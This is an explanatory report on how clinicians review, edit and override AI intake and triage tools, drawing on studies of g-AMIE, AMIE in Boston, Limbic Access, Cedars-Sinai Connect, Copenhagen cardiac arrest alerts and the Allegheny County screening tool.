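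g-AMIE's interview has three phases. It first takes a general history, covering the complaint, past illnesses, medicines, family and habits. Before each reply, it updates a summary of what the patient has reported and uses it to decide what to ask next. The second phase begins once it has enough information for a first list of possible diagnoses or reaches a limit on the number of turns. It then revises the list at every turn and asks questions that would help distinguish between the possible diagnoses. In the third phase, it presents its summary to the patient, asks for corrections, invites questions and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

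A separate guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If it detects individual advice, it rewrites the reply, making up to three attempts per turn. Instructions to the chatbot alone might not be enough, because worried patients ask outright whether they have cancer, and a model trained to be helpful may answer. Even people disagree about what counts as advice. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations and agreed on about 80% of them. The guardrail agent's classifications matched the final labels 96% of the time, but the researchers had based those labels on the two students who agreed with each other most.

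After the interview, another component writes a SOAP note, a standard format that physicians use. "Subjective" covers what the patient reports, "Objective" covers measurements and test results, "Assessment" ranks the possible diagnoses with reasons, and "Plan" lists the next steps. The software writes the first two parts, then uses them and the transcript to write the other two. Finally, it drafts a message to the patient. A mistake early in the note can affect the diagnosis. In one case, the note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so the assessment ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

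The physician reviews all this on a screen that the researchers call the clinician cockpit, which shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. She can edit the note and the message, and must then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no advice until she decides, so this is a review gate in the strict sense. But an override is harder to define for several paragraphs of text than for an acuity level, because some edits, such as cutting a sentence for brevity, hardly express disagreement in the way that replacing the leading diagnosis does.

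In one published example, an actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain, nausea and two recent episodes of vomiting. g-AMIE asked about her diet, weight, medicines and family, but not about what the vomit looked like. When it summarised the conversation and asked whether it had missed anything, she said the vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding in the upper gut. The note then listed a peptic ulcer as the first diagnosis and recommended an urgent endoscopy. The closing question brought out this symptom only because the patient thought it was worth mentioning.

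The reviewing physician added a warning to go to hospital if the vomiting returned, then sent the message. It advised the patient to avoid spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol, but not ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers. She had told g-AMIE that she took ibuprofen for headaches, and her answer was in the transcript on the physician's screen. The log would show an approval with one sensible edit and no sign of the omission.

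### Physicians' edits in the simulated trial

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 invented scenarios. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 40 human interviewers followed the same rules as g-AMIE, taking a history, withholding advice, and writing a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases in the cockpit without being told who had done the interview. Nineteen other physicians rated the work before and after the reviewers' edits, with access to each scenario's correct diagnosis and recommended next steps.

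The human groups are a poor guide to how clinicians normally perform, because none of the clinicians had trained for this way of working. Physicians, who are used to explaining their thinking during a consultation, kept to the ban on advice in only 71.7% of consultations, compared with 90% for g-AMIE and 91.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The groups are more useful for showing how the same reviewers treated drafts of different quality. By an automated rating, g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the physicians.

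| Share of the 60 scenarios | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Reviewer saw no clinically significant reason to edit the message | 55% | 45% | 58.3% |
| Edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |

Reviewers overrode g-AMIE in 6.7% of the scenarios if only a refusal to send the message counts as an override. The rate could be as high as 45% if any clinically significant edit counts. Anyone who publishes an override rate for a system like this has to explain which definition they used.

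The edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in four scenarios and worsened it in 13. For diagnosis, the review therefore failed the test set out earlier for acuity levels, which requires it to correct more errors than it adds. This is partly because edits could not improve a diagnosis that was already right, but could make it worse. Vedadi and colleagues also raise the possibility of regression towards the mean.

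A further reason is probably that g-AMIE's reviewers read the same conversation the software had used, so they could improve on its diagnosis only by reasoning better from the same facts. They seldom did so with a system that was right four times in five. The triage nurse in the earlier example, by contrast, overrode the software because she had noticed the patient's confusion, which it had no information about.

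Rating only the diagnosis misses some of what the reviewers contributed. They corrected fabricated or wrongly recalled details in g-AMIE's output, added safety warnings and improved the advice on follow-up. Many other edits shortened the notes, for example by removing the reasons for each diagnosis. A rater may mark down a shorter note as less complete, although a busy colleague would welcome it. In interviews, reviewers said they edited for the patient, the next clinician and the billing department, but the independent raters may have pictured a different setting. The raters judged the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and in 43.3% they thought the reviewer had not made the right edits to the message. The raters' judgments deserve more weight than the reviewers' on the diagnosis, because the raters had the correct answer, but disagreements about wording and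 emphasis are matters of opinion between doctors.

The most worrying errors for clinical intake concerned urgency. g-AMIE and both human groups often under-triaged, failing to direct patients to more urgent care when the scenario required it. Reviewers frequently added such directions, but the cockpit had no button for them. A physician who thought a patient belonged in an emergency department had to either request a follow-up consultation or write the direction into the message. The log recorded the edited message as an approval, so disagreements about urgency could be missing from the record of overrides. Seven of the 20 reviewers gave interviews, and participants asked for ways to call the patient, order tests or arrange emergency care directly.

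Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. The saving over an ordinary visit may well be smaller, because the two times come from different studies and few physicians normally consult by typing. Reviewers took slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the human interviewers' cases because g-AMIE's notes were longer. They also found the editing mentally demanding.

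The reviewers did not know which drafts came from an AI, whereas reviewers in a real clinic would, so the trial provides little evidence about automation bias. However, the long notes may have revealed which drafts were g-AMIE's. Google funded the study and employed its authors.

### AMIE with real patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults completed a conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. Clinic staff had already decided that these patients did not need emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Two patients missed their appointments, leaving 98 for analysis.

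Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients what their diagnosis might be, framed as something to discuss with their clinician. Nobody could approve those words before the patient read them. Instead, a physician watched each conversation live through a video call on which the patient shared the screen. The supervisor's own camera and microphone were off. Seven internists did this work, under instructions to stop the conversation for any of four reasons:

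- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or others
- significant distress caused by the conversation
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

Afterwards the supervisor spoke with the patient and corrected any errors.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but on three occasions they spoke to the patient, either during the conversation or at its end. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The headline result of zero safety stops doesn't include these remarks, although two of them concerned urgency, the main thing intake has to get right.

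With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. That limit applies only to similar patients under similar supervision. The patients knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed how they used the chatbot. Nobody in the study went on to emergency care, so the study cannot show whether AMIE would have recognised a patient who needed it. Two further patients had to leave the study partway through their conversations because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related or mental health concern. The clinic's ordinary booking process had misclassified their reasons for visiting before any AI was involved.

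A different clinician then saw each patient, with access to the transcript and a summary that included AMIE's possible diagnoses. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they said they hadn't had a chance to read the material. Research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it, which took time. Not reading the material mattered less here than it would in a review gate, where it would be a serious failure, because the clinician was going to question and examine the patient anyway. Clinicians found the material helpful in 75% of the other 44 surveys, and in 57% they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. The surveys don't show whether those changes were for the better.

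Three internists read each patient's chart eight weeks later, without seeing AMIE's output, and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of the 98 cases (90%) and ranked it first in 55 (56%).

This standard is stronger than the opinion of whoever saw the patient on the day, but it isn't fully independent of AMIE. In 52 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgement, and many of the clinicians had read AMIE's list before deciding. Blinding the three internists could not remove that influence from the chart. AMIE did somewhat better in these 52 cases than in the 46 where a test confirmed the diagnosis, but the difference was not statistically significant. It could reflect AMIE's influence on the clinicians or the fact that minor complaints are easier to diagnose. The 46 test-confirmed cases are the better evidence,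 and AMIE's accuracy was still high in them.

Brodeur and colleagues also found that AMIE's confidence rose as conversations went on but did not predict whether the diagnosis was right. This version's confidence scores would therefore have been little help to a clinic that tried to save physicians' time by sending them only the low-confidence cases.

### Live and delayed review compared

A live supervisor can obtain information that the chatbot failed to collect. The supervisor in Boston who suspected an emergency asked the patient about it and had an answer within minutes. A g-AMIE reviewer with the same suspicion could only request another consultation. Delay is also dangerous in itself. g-AMIE told the woman with the coffee-ground vomit to expect instructions by email, so her safety depended on how soon a physician opened the case. A service that reviews cases later needs a way to alert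 a clinician immediately to a patient like her.

The drawback of live supervision is the clinician time it takes. In Boston, it occupied one physician for the whole conversation, and a second clinician still had to see the patient. Vedadi and colleagues argue that live supervision cannot expand far because it depends on clinicians being free when patients want to talk. They describe an intermediate arrangement at the telehealth platform Alan, where a general practitioner must rate each reply from a chatbot called Mo within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over.

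The two studies also produced very different records: three remarks in 100 conversations in Boston, and clinically significant edits in a large share of g-AMIE's cases. The Boston supervisors were watching for harm, whereas the g-AMIE reviewers could change any sentence they disliked. The patients and underlying models also differed, so the gap doesn't show that AMIE became much safer between the studies. The detailed edits are probably more useful for finding faults in the AI, provided that someone separates corrections of fact from additions and changes of style. The Boston threshold would have left most small errors unrecorded, including recurring ones.

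### Limbic Access: a later change of treatment as a delayed override

NHS Talking Therapies is England's public service for people with anxiety and depression. Patients can refer themselves, and a clinician then assesses them and chooses a treatment. Limbic Access, a chatbot made by the London company Limbic, runs on a service's website. It checks eligibility, gives the patient standard symptom questionnaires and sends a report to the assessing clinician. About 40% of Talking Therapies services use it, according to *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025), an evaluation by NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to adopt.

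Limbic Access can also suggest a "problem descriptor", the service's label for what is wrong, such as social anxiety. The national manual for Talking Therapies requires a clinician to complete a full assessment before anyone allocates a descriptor, so the assessment serves as the clinician's review of the suggestion. NICE left this function out of its evaluation. It allowed services to use the chatbot for three years to gather information, while the company collects more evidence, including on how the chatbot affects clinicians' decisions.

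The assessing clinician also decides how intensive the treatment should be, for example guided self-help or a course of sessions with a more highly trained therapist. If that choice proves wrong, a clinician can later "step up" or "step down" the treatment. This change can serve as a delayed override because it replaces an earlier classification based on what has happened since. The clinician who makes it knows far more than the assessor did. She may have met the patient several times and seen whether the treatment is helping, whereas an assessment takes less than an hour on average. She is also acting for the patient's sake, with no AI suggestion to accept or reject. Services routinely record these changes, so collecting this measure takes almost no extra work.

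This measure also has weaknesses. A step up in treatment is not always a correction, since a service may start with the lighter treatment and offer more if that fails. Some patients get worse for unforeseeable reasons. The measure also misses wrong allocations when the patient drops out or stays in the unsuitable treatment to the end. And because a change of treatment reverses the clinician's decision, which may or may not have followed the chatbot's report, it reflects the errors of both together.

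*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) used this measure at nine services run by one provider. It compared 21,568 patients who referred themselves through Limbic Access with 43,294 who came by other routes, such as a phone call, a web form or a doctor's referral. Among the patients who finished treatment, 5.8% of the Limbic group changed treatment level, compared with 10.5% of the others. The Limbic patients also had shorter assessments (41.6 minutes against 54.4), dropped out less often (21.9% against 26.7%) and recovered more often (58% against 27.4%).

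The recovery figures are a reason to treat the other results with caution. A referral chatbot is unlikely to double a patient's chance of recovery, so the two groups probably differed from the start. People who find the website and complete the questionnaires may be more motivated than those referred by a doctor. Rollwage and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out but consider it unlikely, because a related study found that overall recovery rates rose at providers that adopted the tool, relative to similar providers that did not. That is a fair argument for some benefit, but hardly for one this large. Some of the researchers also developed and sell the product.

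The adjustment for severity is a particular problem for the change-of-treatment result. The researchers used each patient's first assigned treatment level to measure how ill the patient was, but the accuracy of that assignment is what they were trying to judge. If an assessor underestimated a patient's illness, the adjustment does too. The starting level also limits which way a patient can move, since someone at the lowest level can only go up. The Limbic patients started at lower levels on average.

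A comparison within the Limbic group is a better test of whether the chatbot's information helped. About 3% of its users did not complete the clinical questions. If the answers helped assessors choose the right level, these patients should have had more changes of treatment later. There was no significant difference, but only 153 of these patients had finished treatment. About nine of them would have had a change at the Limbic group's overall rate, and about 16 at the rate for other referral routes, so the comparison could have missed a real effect. The lower rate of changes may be due to the chatbot, but this study doesn't establish it.

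The study also didn't compare the problems the chatbot suggested with those the therapists recorded, so it contains no override rate in the usual sense. A service could learn a lot by keeping both labels and any later change. Suppose the chatbot suggests social anxiety, the assessor records depression, and the treating therapist changes the label to social anxiety six weeks later. That would be evidence that the assessor's override was unnecessary. If the assessor had accepted social anxiety and the treating therapist had later changed it to depression, the change would point to an AI error that the intake review missed. Delayed overrides can expose some of the errors among confirmed cases, which the intake review's own log never does. They can't replace a random audit, because they still depend on someone noticing that the treatment isn't working.

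### A gate that flags nearly every draft

Some designs run automatic checks before the clinician's review, to direct her attention to likely errors. *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling* (Yang and Ha, *JMIR Formative Research*, August 2026) proposes such checks for software that summarises counselling sessions, and the same design could screen an intake chatbot's report. The checks look for claims that the source does not support, missing references to self-harm, violence or addiction, premature diagnoses, private details and missing sections. A clinician must then approve the draft, edit it, reject it or ask for more assessment. If she edits or rejects it because of an unsupported claim, she must record why, and she must also give a reason for dismissing any high-risk content.

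Yang and Ha ran a set of keyword and length rules on 139 summaries drafted by a Korean language model. The rules flagged 127 of them (91.4%) at least once. The most common flag, on 76 drafts, was for medical-sounding language. Another 57 flags were for content that appeared unsupported, and eight drafts appeared to leave out a reference to self-harm or suicide. No expert checked the flags and no clinician used the rules, so these figures are not error rates or override rates. Some rules also compared the draft with a reference summary, which a working service would not usually have.

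When nine in ten drafts are flagged, the flags hardly help a reviewer decide where to look. The eight possible omissions of suicide risk are scattered among 127 flagged drafts, and a reviewer who has spent the morning on medical-sounding adjectives may be less alert when one of the eight comes up. It would be safer to show reviewers those eight first and leave the adjectives for ordinary editing.

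## Who was right when the human and the AI disagreed

Few services have collected the outside evidence needed to judge who was right in a disagreement. Researchers have obtained such evidence from expert ratings at a virtual clinic in Los Angeles, a national register of cardiac arrests in Denmark, and recalculated risk scores at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania.

### Expert ratings at a virtual urgent care clinic

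The hospital group Cedars-Sinai runs an online clinic, Cedars-Sinai Connect, as a joint venture with K Health, which makes the clinic's AI. A patient first answers about 25 questions in a five-minute chat. The software combines the answers with the patient's medical record, ranks the possible diagnoses and suggests prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and makes the decisions.

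Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, compared the software's suggestions with physicians' decisions in 461 visits from June and July 2024. The patients were adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. A visit counted as agreement only if the software and the physician matched on everything, including the type of diagnosis, the drug and its dose, the tests and any referral. They agreed in 262 visits (56.8%) and disagreed in 199.

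Four experienced physicians adjudicated all 199 disagreements and a random sample of 85 agreements, which served as a form of confirmed-case audit. Two of them read each patient's answers and the transcript of the video visit, then rated both the human and the AI as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. If their ratings differed by more than one grade, a third joined them to discuss the case.

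Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025) reported that the AI received higher grades than the physicians. This is true on average, but in 67.9% of visits the grades were equal. The AI's suggestions were better in 20.8% of visits and the physicians' decisions in 11.3%. The researchers weighted these percentages to represent all 461 visits.

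Those percentages include the visits on which the physician and the AI agreed, where the ratings could hardly differ. If every difference in ratings came from the 199 disagreements, the AI did better in 48% of them, nearly twice the physician's 26%, and the remaining 26% were ties. If some of the differences came from visits where the two agreed, the share of ties would be higher.

The published ratings also allow a rough test of what the physicians added. In the table, "optimal" and "reasonable" count as acceptable, and "inadequate" and "potentially harmful" count as poor.

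| Estimated visits, out of 461 | Physician's decision acceptable | Physician's decision poor |
|---|---|---|
| AI's suggestion acceptable | 327 | 70 |
| AI's suggestion poor | 39 | 25 |

If the physicians had been reviewing the AI's suggestions, they would have caught 39 of the 64 poor ones (61%) and replaced 70 of the 397 acceptable ones (18%) with poor ones. Patients would have received 95 poor decisions, compared with 64 from the AI alone.

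Nobody knows whether the physicians were reviewing the suggestions, because they had to scroll down the screen to see them. ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care* reports that Caroline Goldzweig, a senior author on the study, called this "the major uncertainty". A physician who never saw a suggestion has not overridden it, so the 70 visits in the upper right of the table could be under-reliance, or the clinic may have put good advice where busy doctors didn't look. Training might help with under-reliance, but moving the advice up the screen would be an easier place to start.

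The same gap in the record makes the 25 shared failures hard to interpret. Physicians made a poor decision in 39% of the visits where the AI's suggestion was poor, compared with 18% of other visits. Some physicians may have followed bad advice, which would be automation bias, but some patients may have been difficult for anyone to treat.

### Why the physicians and the AI differed

Adjudicators gave reasons for 111 disagreements in which the two sides' ratings differed and at least one was poor. The AI did better in 71 of these. Most often, the physician had omitted a test or treated the patient without one, for example by not ordering a urine culture for someone with recurrent urinary infections. Other physicians prescribed antibiotics for viral infections or failed to send a patient for an in-person examination. The AI's advantage was greatest for urinary symptoms, where it did better in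 40.8% of visits and the physician in 9.2%. For respiratory symptoms the gap was much smaller, 15.9% against 11.7%.

The physicians did better in the other 40. For example, the AI suggested sending young, healthy people with Covid-19 to an emergency department, and the physicians did not. About three in ten of the physicians' better decisions came from new information. They learned something on the video call that the patient had left out of the chat, or saw a sign such as bleeding on the surface of the eye. In other cases the software had the relevant fact and misused it. For example, it overlooked a history of heart failure in a patient who coughed at night and became breathless when lying down.

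Several features of the study favoured the AI. The researchers chose symptoms on which the AI had been accurate in earlier work. The software also withheld its suggestions in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, because it classified the need for emergency care as uncertain, and the researchers excluded those visits. An "optimal" rating required following clinical guidelines, and K Health had built guideline rules into the software. The adjudicators could tell which recommendations came from the AI. They read transcripts rather than watching the videos, so they missed anything a physician saw but didn't mention. Nobody followed up the patients. K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped conduct the adjudication.

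The finding about omitted tests is probably sound, because an expert can check an order against a guideline regardless of who wrote the order. The overall margin is less certain, and it doesn't cover the patients for whom the AI withheld advice, who may well be the ones intake staff worry about most.

### Copenhagen: a sensitive alarm that was usually false

Disagreements about cardiac arrest can be settled more firmly than by expert opinion, because a register later records whether the arrest happened. In Copenhagen, people who call the emergency number 112 speak to a nurse or paramedic, who must judge from the conversation whether someone's heart has stopped. If they suspect an arrest, they send an ambulance and a physician and tell the caller how to give chest compressions.

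Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analysed these calls as they happened. It transcribed the speech, recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second, and could alert the dispatcher when the probability crossed a threshold. Between September 2018 and December 2019, the researchers randomised 5,242 calls that the software had flagged as possible arrests, showing the dispatcher the alert in about half and suppressing it in the rest. They then used the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry to identify which patients had really had an arrest. After excluding the false alerts and some other calls, such as those where someone had already started resuscitation, they analysed 654 arrests.

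The software detected 85.0% of arrests across the 169,049 calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. Showing dispatchers the alerts made little difference. They recognised 93.1% of arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, although the software raised its alert about 20 seconds sooner.

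The trial had little room to show a benefit. The researchers analysed only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference used to plan the trial's size. By a rough calculation, the observed gain of 2.6 points is compatible with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7. The result therefore doesn't establish that the alerts were useless, though dispatchers did fail to recognise 22 arrests with a correct alert on the screen.

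### When ignoring an alert is usually right

Those 22 calls are under-reliance by definition, but the dispatchers had good reason to doubt the software. In the group that saw the alerts, 82.2% of the alerts were false. The software correctly passed over 97.4% of calls without an arrest, compared with 99.6% for dispatchers. Because only 1,110 of the 169,049 calls concerned an arrest that the software could have detected, the remaining 2.6% came to about 4,400 false alarms.

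Across both groups, the dispatchers sent less than the full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 calls with a false alert. They also failed to recognise 54 arrests that the software had flagged. Dispatchers who did not follow an alert were therefore right about 28 times for every time they were wrong. If they had followed every alert, they would have sent about 28 unnecessary full responses for each extra arrest they recognised.

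That doesn't settle whether she should have declined, because a patient can die if an arrest is missed, while an unnecessary response ties up an ambulance and a physician for a while. Following every alert would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, which a service with ambulances to spare might reasonably accept. We can't tell from the trial how many of the 54 patients would have survived.

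A service that wants dispatchers to act on alerts that are usually false has to explain this trade-off to them. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have given the dispatchers more education, and that the software needed to raise fewer false alarms. The alert's design may also have contributed. As *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out, the software didn't explain its predictions, so a dispatcher who doubted an alert couldn't see what had prompted it. The dispatcher could still have asked the caller again about the patient's breathing. Between 30% and 60% of people in cardiac arrest gasp or snore, and callers and dispatchers often mistake this for normal breathing, according to *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024). An alert that prompted dispatchers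 to ask this question might have been more useful than one that only flagged a suspected cardiac arrest, but the trial didn't test that.

Later research has done little to settle the matter. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found 62 studies of how dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest. The only randomised trial among them tested machine-learning alerts and found no difference. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies of AI in emergency calls and dispatch published from January 2021 to August 2026. Two were randomised trials, which showed no consistent improvement. Eleven of the others developed models from past records, and none tested its model on independent data. Researchers have built many new models but learned little about whether dispatchers would act on them.

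### Allegheny County: a glitch that produced wrong scores

The Copenhagen dispatchers ignored some correct alerts, while hotline staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, sometimes received wrong scores from their software. The hotline takes calls about possible child abuse or neglect, and call workers decide whether to "screen in" each case for investigation. Their work resembles clinical intake because they have to judge urgency from an incomplete account.

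Since August 2016, a tool has given the workers a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records with public services. The tool predicts whether the authorities will later remove a child from the home and whether someone will call about the child again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the case becomes a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

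Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some of the database queries supplying the tool's inputs had returned zeros instead of real values, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the score the tool should have displayed for each call and compared it with the one the worker had seen.

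This comparison let researchers measure how much workers relied on the score. Suppose two calls both show a score of 13, but one should have shown 18. A worker who relied only on the score would treat them alike. If workers investigate the call that should have shown 18 more often, they must be using other information. Researchers could not ethically have shown workers wrong scores for real children on purpose, but the glitch had already done so.

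Workers treated such calls differently. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all calls the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They therefore followed most of the wrong flags, but less often than flags overall, even though nobody had told them of the fault and rejecting a flag required a supervisor's approval. They compensated better for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high, where a clear difference appeared only among the highest scores.

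A recalculated score is only a prediction, so the researchers also looked at what happened after the investigations. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the workers' judgement, but only for the calls they chose to investigate. Nobody visited the families they screened out, and a clinic that adjudicates only its overrides has the same gap in its evidence.

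The recalculation also has a weakness, because some inputs changed when people's recorded roles in a case changed over time, for example when a different adult became the alleged perpetrator. If an investigation led to such a change and the change raised the recalculated score, the worker would appear to have spotted a risk that entered the records only later. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the faulty zeros, and the differences are large enough that the role changes are unlikely to explain the whole result.

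### What transfers to a clinic

The workers could open the original records, where the family's history was still correct, and they had heard the call, so they didn't need to realise that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access a key reason for the result. They also note that the workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. These explanations are based on the setting and discussions with staff, and the study couldn't test them.

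If a faulty connection causes the AI to treat a patient as taking no medicines, a nurse with the medicines list open can correct for it, but a physician who sees only the AI's summary probably can't. The study doesn't show that reviewers would do as well when the AI has the right facts but draws the wrong conclusion. Its findings also may not apply to nurses who have always worked with the software, or to those with two minutes for each patient.

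The glitch also left a pattern that a manager could have looked for. Workers investigated around 30% of the calls that displayed the lowest scores, but very few of the calls that should have displayed them. From the log alone, this could have looked like staff stubbornly ignoring a good tool. Someone who reopened a random 50 of those calls and compared the displayed inputs with the original records would probably have noticed the zeros and found the fault.

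### When the adjudicators disagree

At Cedars-Sinai, the expert adjudicators had trouble agreeing about the visits on which the AI and the physician had disagreed. They needed a third adjudicator for 114 of those 199 visits (57%), but for only 2 of the 85 visits they examined where the AI and physician had agreed. Disagreement between clinician and AI is therefore a good sign that a case is difficult, and adjudicators' verdicts are less reliable on difficult cases. The final ratings matched fairly well, with a kappa of 0.756 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But adjudicators gave some of those ratings after discussing the case, so the kappa overstates how well they agreed independently.

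*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured physicians' disagreement about triage more directly. Ten physicians judged written cases. For each case, three of them separately answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether someone should see the patient in person, and whether the patient needed a test, referral or other medical resource. The majority's answer counted as correct.

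Individual physicians matched the majority 90.5% of the time on cases in their original wording. They matched it most often on whether the patient needed a visit (94.0%) and least often on whether the patient could manage at home (85.4%), a central question at intake. On a separate measure, agreement among the physicians was 92.7% overall but 85.9% for posts that patients had written on an internet forum. Of the benchmark's material, these posts are probably the most similar to what an intake chatbot receives.

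Even the physicians' 90.5% agreement with the majority is inflated, because each physician's vote helped decide that majority. A physician from outside the panel would probably have matched it less often. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, matched it 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians did. The model's answers were therefore typical of the panel's opinion, but they could still be wrong about the patients. If two of three physicians would send a patient home and the patient then collapses, the third physician still counts as wrong on the benchmark.

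Disagreement of this size can swamp a confirmed-case audit. In the invented clinic's first year, 3.5% of the accepted classifications were wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain about 10 errors. Suppose that each case turns on a yes-or-no question and a single adjudicator gets 9.5% of such questions wrong. She would report errors in

0.035 × 0.905 + 0.965 × 0.095 = 12.3% of the sample,

or about 37 cases, most of which the clinic had handled correctly. If three adjudicators voted and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be wrong only 2.5% of the time and would report about 18 errors. That is much better, but still nearly twice the true number. Real adjudicators would do worse than this, because they tend to stumble over the same difficult cases.

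Giving adjudicators more information may help somewhat. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed how physicians judged answers in a dataset for testing medical AI. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that they would disagree, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. The identity of the physician explained just 2.4% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing individual physicians would have achieved little. But missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3%, and most of the variation had no identifiable cause. An audit should therefore give its adjudicators the full record and keep their separate votes. If they still disagree after discussion, it should record the case as "undecided", because forcing a verdict would blame the AI or the clinician for an error on the basis of one vote.

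### When an override counts against the AI, and when against the reviewer

By the earlier formula, the odds that the AI was wrong in an overridden case are e·c to (1 − e)·n. They vary widely between services. In Copenhagen, the odds were about 28 to 1 that an alert the dispatcher didn't follow was wrong. At Cedars-Sinai, counting only the visits where one side was acceptable and the other poor, they were 39 to 70, so the physician was more likely to be wrong. An override is therefore weak evidence of who was wrong until a service has adjudicated enough of its own overrides to know its odds.

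Even a correct override may not reveal a fault. The Copenhagen software's designers accepted some false alerts when they set its threshold to catch more cardiac arrests, so an ignored false alert showed only that the software was working as intended. A sudden rise in false alerts, or a cluster of them among callers with a particular accent, would have been a reason to suspect a fault.

An override is good evidence that the AI was wrong when the clinician can name a fact the software lacked or had wrong, and someone can confirm it. One such case may be enough to reveal a broken data feed. Without such a fact, an override is more persuasive when several clinicians make it, though they may all share a bad habit, such as prescribing antibiotics for viral infections.

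The evidence that the reviewer was wrong is strongest when the reviewer and the AI had the same facts, a clear standard favours the AI, and the reviewer saw its advice but gave no reason for rejecting it. For example, a physician who reads a suggestion to order a urine culture for a patient with recurrent infections, and prescribes without one, has probably made a mistake. Overrides from reviewers who usually do worse than the AI, such as the nurses who seldom agreed with TriageGO, deserve less weight as evidence about the software. Someone should still read their reasons, because one of them may be the only person to have noticed a real fault.

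## Finding faults by reading why clinicians overrode an alert

A single override rarely settles who was right, but many overrides of the same kind can lead an investigator to a fault. Hospitals have the most practice finding faults this way with rule-based alerts in electronic health records, which are older than the AI systems described so far. A programmer writes the rule in advance, for example to warn the doctor if a patient on a certain heart drug has low potassium. When a patient's record meets the rule's conditions, an alert appears on the clinician's screen. Overriding it here means dismissing it without doing what it recommends. According to *Learning from Disagreement*, researchers have studied such overrides for two decades, beginning with drug safety.

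Alert rules are easier to check than AI classifiers. If an alert appears when its written conditions aren't met, the rule has malfunctioned, and an investigator can establish that without deciding what was best for the patient. An AI that assigns acuity levels has no written conditions to check its output against, so the investigator also needs adjudication to establish which level was correct.

### Complaints as a guide to broken rules

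At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, a student researcher reading through alert overrides happened to notice that some of the typed comments were furious. The group kept these comments for auditing, and they didn't normally reach the people who maintained the alerts. Staff investigated a few of the rules that clinicians had complained about and found that some were broken.

In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) tested whether override comments could expose faults systematically. Of the 282 rules that produced at least one alert between May 2015 and March 2017, they examined the 120 with at least ten comments. For each rule, one reviewer read up to 50 randomly chosen comments (4,868 in all) and checked them against the patients' charts and the rule's logic. A second reviewer assessed the findings.

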